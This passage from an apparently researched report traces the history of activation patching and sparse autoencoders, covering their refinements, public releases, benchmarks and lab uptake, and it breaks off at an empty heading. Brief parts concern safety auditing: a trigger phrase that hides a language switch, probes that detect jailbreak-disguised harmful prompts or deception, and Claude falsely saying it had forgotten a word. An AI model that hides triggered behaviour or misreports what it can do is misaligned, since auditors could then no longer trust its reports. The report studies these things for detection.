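Exact patching has its own problems. Zhang and Nanda repeated the causal tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL, but corrupted the prompt by swapping in another landmark instead of adding noise. The peak around layer 16 almost vanished. Over the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspected that noise pushes the model into states it never normally enters. This was partly supported by a head that helps in the John and Mary task but appeared harmful when they used noise. They did not call the earlier results illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping tokens gave the sharper peak. Fred Zhang, a Berkeley researcher, did the work as an intern at Google, so the study mixes outside and lab research whatever Nanda's affiliation was. The paper lists Nanda as independent, although the Chinchilla study had listed him at DeepMind two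 months earlier, perhaps because the work began before he joined.

Backup components cause a different problem by hiding part of a disabled head's effect. Wang and colleagues found that when they disabled a head that copies the correct name, other heads partly took over. Tom McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind measured this self-repair in a 2023 study, and Heimersheim and Nanda summarise the compensation as about 70% of the lost effect. A head that contributes 2 to the logit difference would then appear to contribute only 0.6. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that backup behaviour had distorted some of their Chinchilla results.

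The sharpest dispute is about patching a single direction in an activation instead of the whole activation, which searches like *Finding Alignments* rely on. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can produce an illusion. Suppose an activation has two directions. The first tracks which name is correct but has no effect on the output, and the second affects the output but is always 0 on normal text. The clean activation is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (−1, 0). Patching along the diagonal replaces only the part of the corrupted activation that lies along (1, 1) with the matching part of the clean one, which gives (0, 1). The patch has switched on the second direction, so the answer may flip. The diagonal then appears to store the name, even though neither direction carries the name to the output on normal text.

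Zhengxuan Wu and Geiger, who had worked together on pyvene, replied with colleagues in January 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitively correct explanations can also meet it, and that the illusions in the experiments came from how the critics trained and evaluated the method. They also credited the critics with advancing the field. The two sides agree that a changed answer alone does not establish what a direction does. A direction found by search needs further tests, such as whether the patched activation resembles anything the model produces on ordinary text.

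### Patching since 2025

There is less published evidence of labs patching their own models after the two DeepMind papers. Conmy had joined Nanda at Google DeepMind by the time of the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, but that doesn't show which methods they use on the lab's models. McGrath had left DeepMind and is listed under the startup Goodfire. Anthropic's main published tool for tracing circuits is now the attribution graph, which traces how learned features influence one another. Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe patching, causal scrubbing, sparse autoencoders and steering in the common language of causal abstraction.

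Researchers still regularly use ordinary patching on open models, including for questions that came from labs. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) returns to multiple-choice answering and uses two kinds of corrupted prompt to separate the letter from the content. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examines whether models pick a rhyme before they write the line, which Anthropic had reported for Claude in 2025. Patching showed that in Gemma-3-27B the information about the rhyme moves to the line break around layer 30, while in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it stays at the last word. Adding a steering vector led to the same conclusion but needed far more data.

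Patching is also relevant to hidden behaviours, which safety auditors want to find. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses patching to trace how a trigger phrase makes a model switch from English to French. Its corrupted prompts replace the trigger with random noise, so Zhang and Nanda's warning may apply to the results.

Some recent work connected with Anthropic makes controlled comparisons without changing activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system that finds unexpected model behaviour and explains it by editing the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes. They did the research in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so it falls between independent and lab work. They also gave AI agents interpretability tools that read activations and asked them to predict the results of such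 edits. These agents did no better than agents that had only read the transcript. The tools did not patch activations, so the result provides little evidence about patching.

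## Who devised sparse autoencoders and their refinements

Activation patching can test a direction in activation space, but someone has to find the direction first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands or millions of candidate directions without anyone having to name the concepts in advance. The method grew out of an exchange between Anthropic and a small group of outsiders in 2022 and 2023. The labs devised four of the seven main refinements since then.

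### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f, and the decoder turns f into an approximation of the activation, x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Each row of the table of weights W_enc reads one feature, and ReLU sets negative readings to zero. Each column of W_dec holds the direction of one feature. The two b terms are constants. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce

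loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, adds up the feature strengths, and λ sets the weight of that sum.

In an invented example, activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder reads along the same directions, and the constants are all 0. For the activation (−1.2, 1.6), the readings are −1.2, 2.0 and −0.56. ReLU turns them into strengths of 0, 2 and 0, and the decoder returns 2 × (−0.6, 0.8), which equals the original activation. With λ = 1, the loss is 0 + 2 = 2.

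The strengths 1.2, 3 and 1 would also rebuild the activation exactly, but their loss is 5.2. Infinitely many combinations rebuild it exactly, because the dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions. The penalty pushes training toward a combination with few active features.

The penalty also makes training underestimate a feature's strength, even when it has found the right feature. For example, if the encoder's constant for the second feature drops to −0.5, that feature's strength falls to 1.5. The squared error rises to 0.25, but the penalty falls to 1.5, and the total of 1.75 is lower than 2. Researchers call this underestimation shrinkage, and several of the refinements are meant to remove it.

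Training could also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Researchers prevented this in the early SAEs by fixing the length of each direction at 1. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

### From dictionary learning to SAEs

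Rebuilding data from a few entries in a learned dictionary goes back at least to a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field. Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied the idea to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). They proposed that a word's vector in context is a sparse sum of "transformer factors". They learned one dictionary for all the layers and interpreted each factor from the inputs that activated it most. They used non-negative sparse coding, which searches iteratively for the dictionary instead of training an encoder. Anthropic's later papers describe the dictionary as having no more features than the activations had dimensions. If so, it could not have separated features in superposition.

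In 2022, Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* suggested dealing with superposition by building models without it, using dictionary learning, or combining the two approaches. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge showed that a very simple version of dictionary learning could work, in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, from the AI safety startup Conjecture.

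They generated fake activations from features they had chosen, with twice as many features as dimensions and only a few active at once. Then they trained an SAE on the data and measured how closely each true feature matched the most similar direction in the SAE. The SAE recovered the features almost completely, even when its dictionary was several times larger than necessary, and did so across an almost tenfold range of L1 penalties. The team had expected that an SAE might reconstruct the data well without finding the true features.

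The results on a real six-layer language model were much less clear, and the team could not tell whether it had found the right settings. In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge described further work from January and February 2023 on a far smaller language model. Those results looked more like the ones from the fake data.

Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and Robert Huben replicated and extended the work in public posts during 2023. That September, they released a manuscript with Aidan Ewart and Sharkey, who supervised it. It was published as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). The team found that SAE features were easier to interpret than neurons when an automated system wrote and scored explanations of both. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, lists the paper on its site.

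Anthropic published its own results on 4 October 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. To check whether the features were an accident of one training run, they trained a second transformer from a different random start and matched each feature with its closest counterpart. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is decent evidence that the method finds stable features, but both transformers had the same design and training data.

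### What the groups knew of each other

The groups were in contact from early on. Conjecture's report cites Anthropic's work on superposition as its motivation and acknowledges comments from Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper. It also discusses an earlier paper by Bricken on a related type of autoencoder. By June 2023 Bricken had replicated the fake-data result at Anthropic.

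Bricken and colleagues explicitly acknowledge what they owed to outside researchers. They tried several classic dictionary-learning algorithms, then settled on an SAE "similar to" the one in Conjecture's report. They chose it partly because an SAE can train on billions of examples, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features the model itself could not access. They credit Sharkey's team with focusing on dictionary learning and SAEs, which Anthropic was exploring as one of several approaches. They call the work of Cunningham's group a parallel investigation.

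In a later comment on the report, Sharkey claimed less than that credit might suggest, guessing that it had saved Anthropic's line of research between 0.1 and 4 months. He also listed his mistakes, such as dividing the L1 penalty by the number of features, which made good settings harder to find. He thought Logan Smith had probably spotted that mistake.

This rates "strong" on the uptake scale because Anthropic named the outside method in its paper and reported using a similar one on a model it had trained. But Anthropic had already suggested dictionary learning and was testing it, so it would probably have reached SAEs anyway. The outsiders contributed by showing early that the simplest version was worth pursuing.

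### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that SAEs could work on a large commercial model, which had been an open question. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token in each, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

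To decide how to allocate their computing budget, the team trained many smaller SAEs and found that the loss fell roughly as a power law as compute increased. The best numbers of features and training steps also followed power laws, so the team could extrapolate to the larger runs. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were never active, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had roughly 12 million active features.

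The team also tested whether features affected behaviour. When a user told Claude to forget a word, the model claimed it had, although a transformer can't erase text that is still in its input. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before Claude answered. When the team set this feature to twice its maximum strength, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. In a few case studies, the team tried to control the model in the same way with a simple direction, the difference between activations on contrasting examples, and mostly failed. They used very few examples, so they didn't conclude that such directions are worse in general.

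The largest problem was the amount of compute required. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. Conjecture had given the same warning in its report, based on a tentative estimate that its small language model had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing that number because readers made too much of it.

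Templeton and colleagues credit the manuscript by Cunningham's group and an earlier Anthropic paper with showing that SAEs could extract interpretable features from transformers. Cunningham, who had joined Anthropic within about eight months of his group's manuscript, is also an author of their study. The study is strong evidence that a method developed partly outside Anthropic was applied to a production model. It was a research project, and the team cautioned against inferring much about safety from it.

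### Separating presence from strength

In the original SAE, a single number represents both whether a feature is present and how strong it is. According to Google DeepMind (2024), the original architecture did not balance these two goals well, and the L1 penalty is a large part of the reason. The penalty discourages weak false activations by shrinking all activations, including the correct ones.

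An outside attempt at a repair came from Wright and Sharkey, who fine-tuned SAEs after training to restore the lost strength. In 2024 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further with the Gated SAE, which computes presence and strength separately for each feature:

gate = 1 if w · x + b_gate > 0, otherwise 0

strength = ReLU(r · (w · x) + b_mag)

f = gate × strength

Here w is the feature's encoder direction and r is a learned scale. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's reading. In the earlier example, the penalty could still pull that reading from 2 down to 1.5, but the gate would stay open and the strength could remain at 2. The team reported that Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features to reconstruct activations comparably well. Templeton and colleagues cite the method as helping with shrinkage, but they used the ordinary L1 penalty when they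 trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet.

OpenAI removed the penalty altogether. Leo Gao and colleagues introduced TopK SAEs in 2024, which keep the k largest readings for each token and set the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc)

If the readings are 1.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 and k is 2, the strengths are 1.9, 0.7, 0 and 0. The values that are kept don't shrink, and the researcher chooses the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. The team used the method to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. OpenAI's paper credits the idea to k-sparse autoencoders, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey published in 2013. This is a strong example of a lab adopting an academic method, though the method came from general machine learning and not from the outside interpretability community. Jeff Wu co-wrote the OpenAI paper, and the 2025 review lists him under Anthropic,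 so he moved from one lab to the other.

Other developers have since adopted TopK. Alibaba's Qwen team used it with k = 100 for its own SAEs, according to *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026).

Google DeepMind's next design kept a separate threshold for each feature. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced the ReLU with a function called JumpReLU, which sets a reading to zero if it is below the threshold θ and otherwise leaves it alone:

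f = z if z > θ, otherwise 0, where z = w · x + b

With a threshold of 0.7, JumpReLU changes a reading of 0.6 to 0 and leaves a reading of 2 unchanged. An ordinary ReLU can remove the 0.6 only by subtracting at least 0.6 from every reading, which would cut the 2 to 1.4 or less. N. Benjamin Erichson and colleagues proposed JumpReLU in a 2019 paper as a defence against inputs designed to fool a neural network.

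JumpReLU SAEs replace the L1 penalty with the L0 penalty, λ times the number of active features. This penalty is the same whether a feature is weakly or strongly active, so it doesn't shrink the feature's activation. But the number of active features doesn't change when a threshold moves slightly, so training gets no signal about which way to move the threshold. The team therefore used an approximate gradient, estimated from pre-activation values very close to it.

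Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that, on activations from Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs gave better reconstruction than other recent designs at a given number of active features. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe the improvement as slight and acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality. Both papers come from the group that devised JumpReLU SAEs. Comparisons between published SAEs don't settle whether the design is better. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* gives reconstruction errors of about 14% for Google's JumpReLU SAEs and 34% for Qwen's TopK SAEs, but the two sets differ in their base models, dictionary sizes and layers.

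### Letting the number of features vary

TopK uses the same number of features, k, for every token, even though a comma probably needs fewer than a technical term. BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda published in 2024, keeps the n × k largest readings across a batch of n tokens, so the number of features can vary from token to token.

Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens, one with readings of 1.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and the other with readings of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. TopK keeps the two largest from each token. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 1.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, so one token gets three features and the other gets one. After training, BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold so that a token's features don't depend on the other tokens in the batch. The result is close to JumpReLU with one threshold for all features.

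Nanda was at Google DeepMind, so the origin counts as mixed. BatchTopK has been popular with outside researchers. For example, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) used BatchTopK SAEs that community members had trained on two Gemma models. There is less evidence of adoption by Google. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) labels the company's Gemma Scope 2 SAEs "Matryoshka BatchTopK JumpReLU" in a table, but its text describes them as JumpReLU SAEs with a Matryoshka loss, which matches Google's description.

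### Matryoshka SAEs and feature absorption

A sparsity penalty can also distort the meaning of a feature. In an invented example, a dictionary has an "animal" feature in the direction (1, 0), and the activation for "elephant" is (1, 1). An SAE could represent this activation with "animal" at strength 1 plus an elephant-specific feature in the direction (0, 1), also at strength 1. But a single "elephant" feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) can represent it alone at strength 1.41. This gives a lower L1 or L0 penalty, so training may leave "animal" inactive on elephants. The specific feature has then absorbed part of the general one, and anyone who used the "animal" feature to look for animals would miss the elephants, with no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

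Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, reduce this problem by training nested dictionaries inside one SAE. If the sizes are m₁ < m₂ < … < m_K, then the loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_K‖² + sparsity penalty

where x̂₁ uses only the first m₁ features, x̂₂ uses the first m₂, and so on. Suppose that the smallest dictionary contains "animal" but not "elephant". On the activation (1, 1), its squared error is 2 if "animal" stays silent and 1 if it is active at strength 1. Training now has a reason to keep the general feature active on elephants, provided that the sparsity penalty isn't too large.

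In an SAE with nested sets of features, the early features tend to be general and the later ones specific. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) used an SAE of this type to study how the brain responds to language. Outsiders had trained it on Gemma 2 2B, with about 32,000 features in five nested sets.

Bussmann, Nanda and two colleagues published Matryoshka training for SAEs in 2025, so its origin is also mixed. They adapted it from a 2022 paper by Aditya Kusupati and colleagues, who trained representations whose first few numbers are useful on their own. Google DeepMind then adopted the method for Gemma Scope 2. Its announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), links to the 2025 paper and credits the technique with resolving "certain flaws" in the company's earlier SAEs. But Nanda worked on both projects, so the adoption is only moderate evidence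 that an idea passed from outside researchers to the lab. McDougall and colleagues still list as an open question whether Matryoshka training fixes feature splitting, in which one general feature breaks into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows.

### Training on what the model does with the reconstruction

The ordinary reconstruction error treats all parts of an activation equally, even those the model doesn't use. Sharkey raised this problem in his comments on the Conjecture report, suggesting that SAEs probably don't learn the features that matter most to the model's computation. In 2024 he, Braun and two colleagues proposed end-to-end SAEs as a solution. They had moved to Apollo Research, which was outside the frontier labs.

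An end-to-end SAE feeds its reconstruction back into the model, and the remaining layers run on it. Training then penalises the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original ones. Each training step takes a lot of compute because it needs a pass through much of the model. Adam Karvonen showed in 2025 that it was enough to train an SAE in the ordinary way and add the KL penalty only for a short final stage.

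McDougall and colleagues used this approach for a select few of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, with the objective

loss = (MSE + α · β · KL) / (1 + β), where α = MSE / KL

MSE is the reconstruction error, and β sets the relative weight of the two goals. If MSE is 0.2 and KL is 0.05, then α is 4, and the scaled KL term is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, the same size as the error. This scaling lets researchers use the same β for different layers, although the raw values may differ enormously.

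Google's use of Apollo's method is the clearest case of uptake among the refinements. Google's paper names the method and Karvonen's revision, gives the formula, and reports using it on Google's own models, which is strong evidence on this report's scale. The evidence covers only research on open models, and Google applied the method to a small part of the release.

### Crosscoders

SAEs trained on separate layers often learn the same feature several times, because the residual stream carries information forward from layer to layer. A model may also build one feature gradually over several layers, in which case no single layer's SAE gives the full picture. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in October 2024 to handle both problems. A crosscoder has one list of features for several layers:

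f = ReLU(W_enc¹ · x¹ + W_enc² · x² + … + b)

x̂ˡ = W_decˡ · f + bˡ for each layer l

Here x¹ and x² are activations for the same token at different layers, and the loss sums their reconstruction errors. Each feature has a separate decoder direction for every layer, so a researcher can see where it appears and how it changes. The same design can compare two models, such as one before and after fine-tuning, by using activations from each model instead of from two layers. Features that appear in only one model may reflect what the fine-tuning changed.

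Google DeepMind adopted the design for Gemma Scope 2 with a restriction it calls weak causality. Each feature reads from one layer and helps reconstruct only that layer and later ones, so information from a later layer isn't used to reconstruct an earlier one. The team trained these crosscoders on four layers of each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth.

To save compute, the team initialized each crosscoder from finished single-layer SAEs. Matryoshka training also helped here because it had put each SAE's most general features first, and the team could take the features from the start of each list. Joining the lists produced many duplicates, so the team went through the layers in order and, for each feature it chose, removed the most similar feature in each later layer.

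This transfer ran from one lab to another, so it is not evidence of influence by outside researchers. Ideas may have moved between the two companies through people as well as papers. Callum McDougall, who led Gemma Scope 2, also co-wrote Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### The mixture in Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in December 2025 as an open set of SAEs and related tools, combines many of these ideas. Its main SAEs use JumpReLU with a Matryoshka loss. McDougall and colleagues also changed the L0 penalty so that it aims for a chosen number of active features, T:

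penalty = λ · (2 / T) · (active features − T)²

With T = 50, the penalty is 4λ for a token with 60 active features and 100λ for one with 100. The ordinary L0 penalty would be 60λ and 100λ, so the new penalty is smaller near the target. The team also penalized features that are active too often, and found that an aggressive setting could eliminate features active on more than 10% of tokens. Other details came from Anthropic. For example, the paper credits Bricken and colleagues with subtracting a learned constant from each activation before encoding it.

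There may be fewer refinements to adopt in future. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, and in the technical paper the team expresses less enthusiasm for new architectures than for using SAEs on practical problems.

The table shows where each method came from and who adopted it. The last column rates the strength of the evidence that a lab took the method from outside the lab.

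| Method | Devised by | Older root | Documented lab use | In Gemma Scope 2? | Uptake from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SAE | Conjecture, 2022, following Anthropic's suggestion of dictionary learning | Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Anthropic, including on Claude 3 Sonnet | Yes, in modified form | Strong |
| Gated | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Not established | Google DeepMind | No, JumpReLU instead | None |
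| TopK | OpenAI, 2024 | Makhzani and Frey, 2013 | OpenAI, on GPT-4; Qwen | No | Strong, for the academic root |
| JumpReLU | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Erichson and colleagues, 2019 | Google DeepMind | Yes, main design | None for the SAE; the function came from outside |
| BatchTopK | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024 (mixed) | TopK | Not established | Not in Google's description | Not established |
| Matryoshka | Bussmann, Nanda and colleagues, 2025 (mixed) | Kusupati and colleagues, 2022 | Google DeepMind | Yes | Moderate, because Nanda worked on both |
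| End-to-end | Apollo Research, 2024; Karvonen, 2025 | Not established | Google DeepMind | Yes, for a few SAEs | Strong |
| Crosscoder | Anthropic, 2024 | Basic SAE | Anthropic; Google DeepMind | Yes, on four layers per model | None |

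## Released dictionaries and what outside tests of them found

Outsiders can run a lab's SAE on new text only if they can also run the model it was trained on. OpenAI published its SAE code and features in 2024. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) includes a comparison that lists OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionaries as having about 128,000, 1 million and 16 million features, all covering the residual stream at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the model. Other researchers could reuse the code and look through the features, but they could not run the GPT-4 dictionaries on new text.

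Google DeepMind avoided this problem by training SAEs on its own open-weight models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs counting versions with different levels of sparsity. They cover the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream in every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They also cover three layers of the 27-billion-parameter version.

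### What the dictionaries cost

Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the computing power needed to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes (PiB) of activations to disk. They trained most of the SAEs on 8 billion tokens. Each token has a vector of a few thousand four-byte numbers, so the activations from a single place in the 9-billion-parameter model filled about 100 tebibytes. The two smaller models have 68 layers in total and three such places per layer, so their activations filled about 17 PiB. The team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them.

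SAEs cost far more to make than probes or steering vectors. Lieberum and colleagues gave this cost as a reason for the release, because it limited what researchers outside industry could attempt.

Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base version and a chat version. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first release, and trained over 1 trillion parameters. Google's announcement does not include a figure for computing power.

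### Dictionaries from outside the labs

Outside groups have made good dictionaries on a smaller scale. Researchers at Fudan University and two Shanghai research institutes (He et al.) trained 256 dictionaries on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, in two sizes for each of four places in the model's 32 layers. One of the four sets consists of transcoders, which predict a feed-forward component's output from its input. The team used public text, so others can repeat the training, whereas Google sampled its text from the private mixture it had used for Gemma.

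The methods mostly came from the labs. Zhengfu He and colleagues started from OpenAI's TopK design, borrowed Anthropic's idea of accounting for the length of each decoder direction, and converted the finished SAEs to a form equivalent to JumpReLU.

A small EleutherAI team, made up of Gonçalo Paulo, Nora Belrose and a colleague, had a grant from Open Philanthropy and computing resources from the company CoreWeave. Their paper, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), introduced skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output. With it they released their training code and checkpoints for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with others to follow. Google included skip transcoders in Gemma Scope 2, the largest open release, and linked to the paper. It recommended them to users after finding that the extra path always helped.

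| Release | Models | Where in the model | Largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 (closed) | Residual stream, one layer | 16 million features |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | Three places in every layer; three layers only for 27B | About 1 million |
| Llama Scope, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Four places in every layer | About 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | All Gemma 3 sizes, base and chat | Three places in every layer, plus transcoders | About 1 million |

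### SAEBench

Most researchers had compared dictionaries by their reconstruction error at a given number of active features. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small open models and scored them on eight measures, several of which test whether an SAE separates different concepts.

In one measure, researchers copy feature strengths from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". With a good SAE, the model may then place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Another measure uses a classifier trained to recognise professions from biased data, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. The researchers set the features most associated with gender to zero and check whether the classifier recognises professions more accurately.

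Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better scores on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than the TopK designs but scored best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Most designs scored worse on the measures of concept separation as their dictionaries grew, but Matryoshka SAEs generally improved.

SAEBench combined outside and lab work. Its two lead researchers were independent, and others came from the nonprofit Decode Research. The team also included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and three people who worked on Google's SAEs (Nanda, Conmy and McDougall). Marks and Nanda supervised the project.

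David Chanin, another member of the SAEBench team, later tested six of the benchmark's measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He reran them with different random seeds, tracked scores as SAEs trained, and used synthetic data where he knew the true features. He found that the profession test and a related measure were unreliable. At some settings their scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE was better than a trained one.

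He also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants more clearly than chance would, and on several, each of the three training runs produced a different winner. Small score differences between published SAE designs may therefore not mean much. Matryoshka SAEs had led on both of the failed measures, so SAEBench now supports them only on the three other measures they won.

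### Feature probes against plain probes

Comparing SAEs with one another can't show whether they are needed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on training probes, a task that already had simpler tools. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each text, they recorded the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

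A plain probe learns directly from the activation. For an SAE probe, the team passed the activation through a Gemma Scope SAE, picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a classifier on only those. They hoped that starting from a few meaningful concepts would help when the training data was poor.

They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Then they compared a researcher who has only five standard methods with one who can also use SAE probes. Each picks the method that does best on validation data and gets that method's score on unseen test data. For example, if a plain probe scores 0.91 in validation and 0.90 on the test, and an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.89, the second researcher picks the SAE probe and ends up 0.01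 worse off. This setup doesn't credit SAEs with wins that a researcher could only identify by looking at the test data.

With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The team then cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. They did worse than plain logistic regression on eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because the team had changed their language.

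SAE features helped the team find mislabelled data and misleading cues, but simple methods without SAEs found similar things. The researchers wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that it was reasonable to keep working on more ambitious SAEs, but that this was different from believing that current ones were great.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran its own test at about the same time and published the results informally in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already make something new possible.

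The training set had 4,046 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. The team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks (text intended to get around a model's safety training). They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. To test whether the probes worked on unfamiliar data, they used a separate set of 3,850 prompts with different sources and jailbreaks.

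A plain linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had expected. The team also trained a plain probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. Its AUC was 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts and less than 0.001 lower on the training prompts, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information.

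The first Gemma Scope paper had reported that SAEs trained on the base model worked almost as well on the chat model, measured by how much they disturbed its predictions. The harmful-intent task revealed a gap that did not show up in this measure. Training the SAEs further on real chat conversations closed about half of the gap.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They fixed the data, which helped the plain probe too.

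The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "magic bullet" and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It shifted effort from basic SAE research to other areas, including comparing models before and after training and studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. It also recommended that researchers judge an interpretability tool by whether it helps with a task that people outside interpretability care about, even if it doesn't find the model's true concepts, and that they compare it with well-made simple alternatives.

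### How much outsiders influenced the change

Smith and colleagues wrote that their own probing results were disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". They gave outside tests as part of the reason for their decision, citing negative results from Kantamneni's team on probing, Farrell's on removing knowledge from a model, and Wu's on steering. They also cited Apollo Research, which had found that plain probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

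But many of those people were not really outsiders. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the Kantamneni paper and the DeepMind post, and Conmy co-wrote both the Farrell paper and the post. The steering result and Apollo's work are the best examples of independent influence. MIT researchers led the Kantamneni study, which is much broader than DeepMind's own test, so outsiders probably did much of the work that made the case convincing. It's hard to say whether DeepMind would have changed course without them, because the same few people worked on both the inside and outside tests. I consider this moderate evidence that outsiders influenced the lab's research priorities, though it doesn't concern an audit.

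### Why Google released Gemma Scope 2 anyway

Even after this, the Google DeepMind team expected SAEs to help with exploratory work, such as debugging strange behaviour, so the December release is less odd than it looks. In its post on the release, the team said it still hoped such tools would be useful to the community. Much of the cost of SAEs is in training them, so one release by a company that can afford it saves many smaller groups the expense.

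In the new suite, Google also addressed one of the faults the team had found by further training every base-model SAE to produce a version for the chat model. McDougall and colleagues cite benefits of the first release to outsiders, linking to studies of hallucination, secrets that a model knows, and safer training. Those studies are evidence that people used Gemma Scope, but less clear evidence that they needed SAEs.

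### Replies in defence of SAEs

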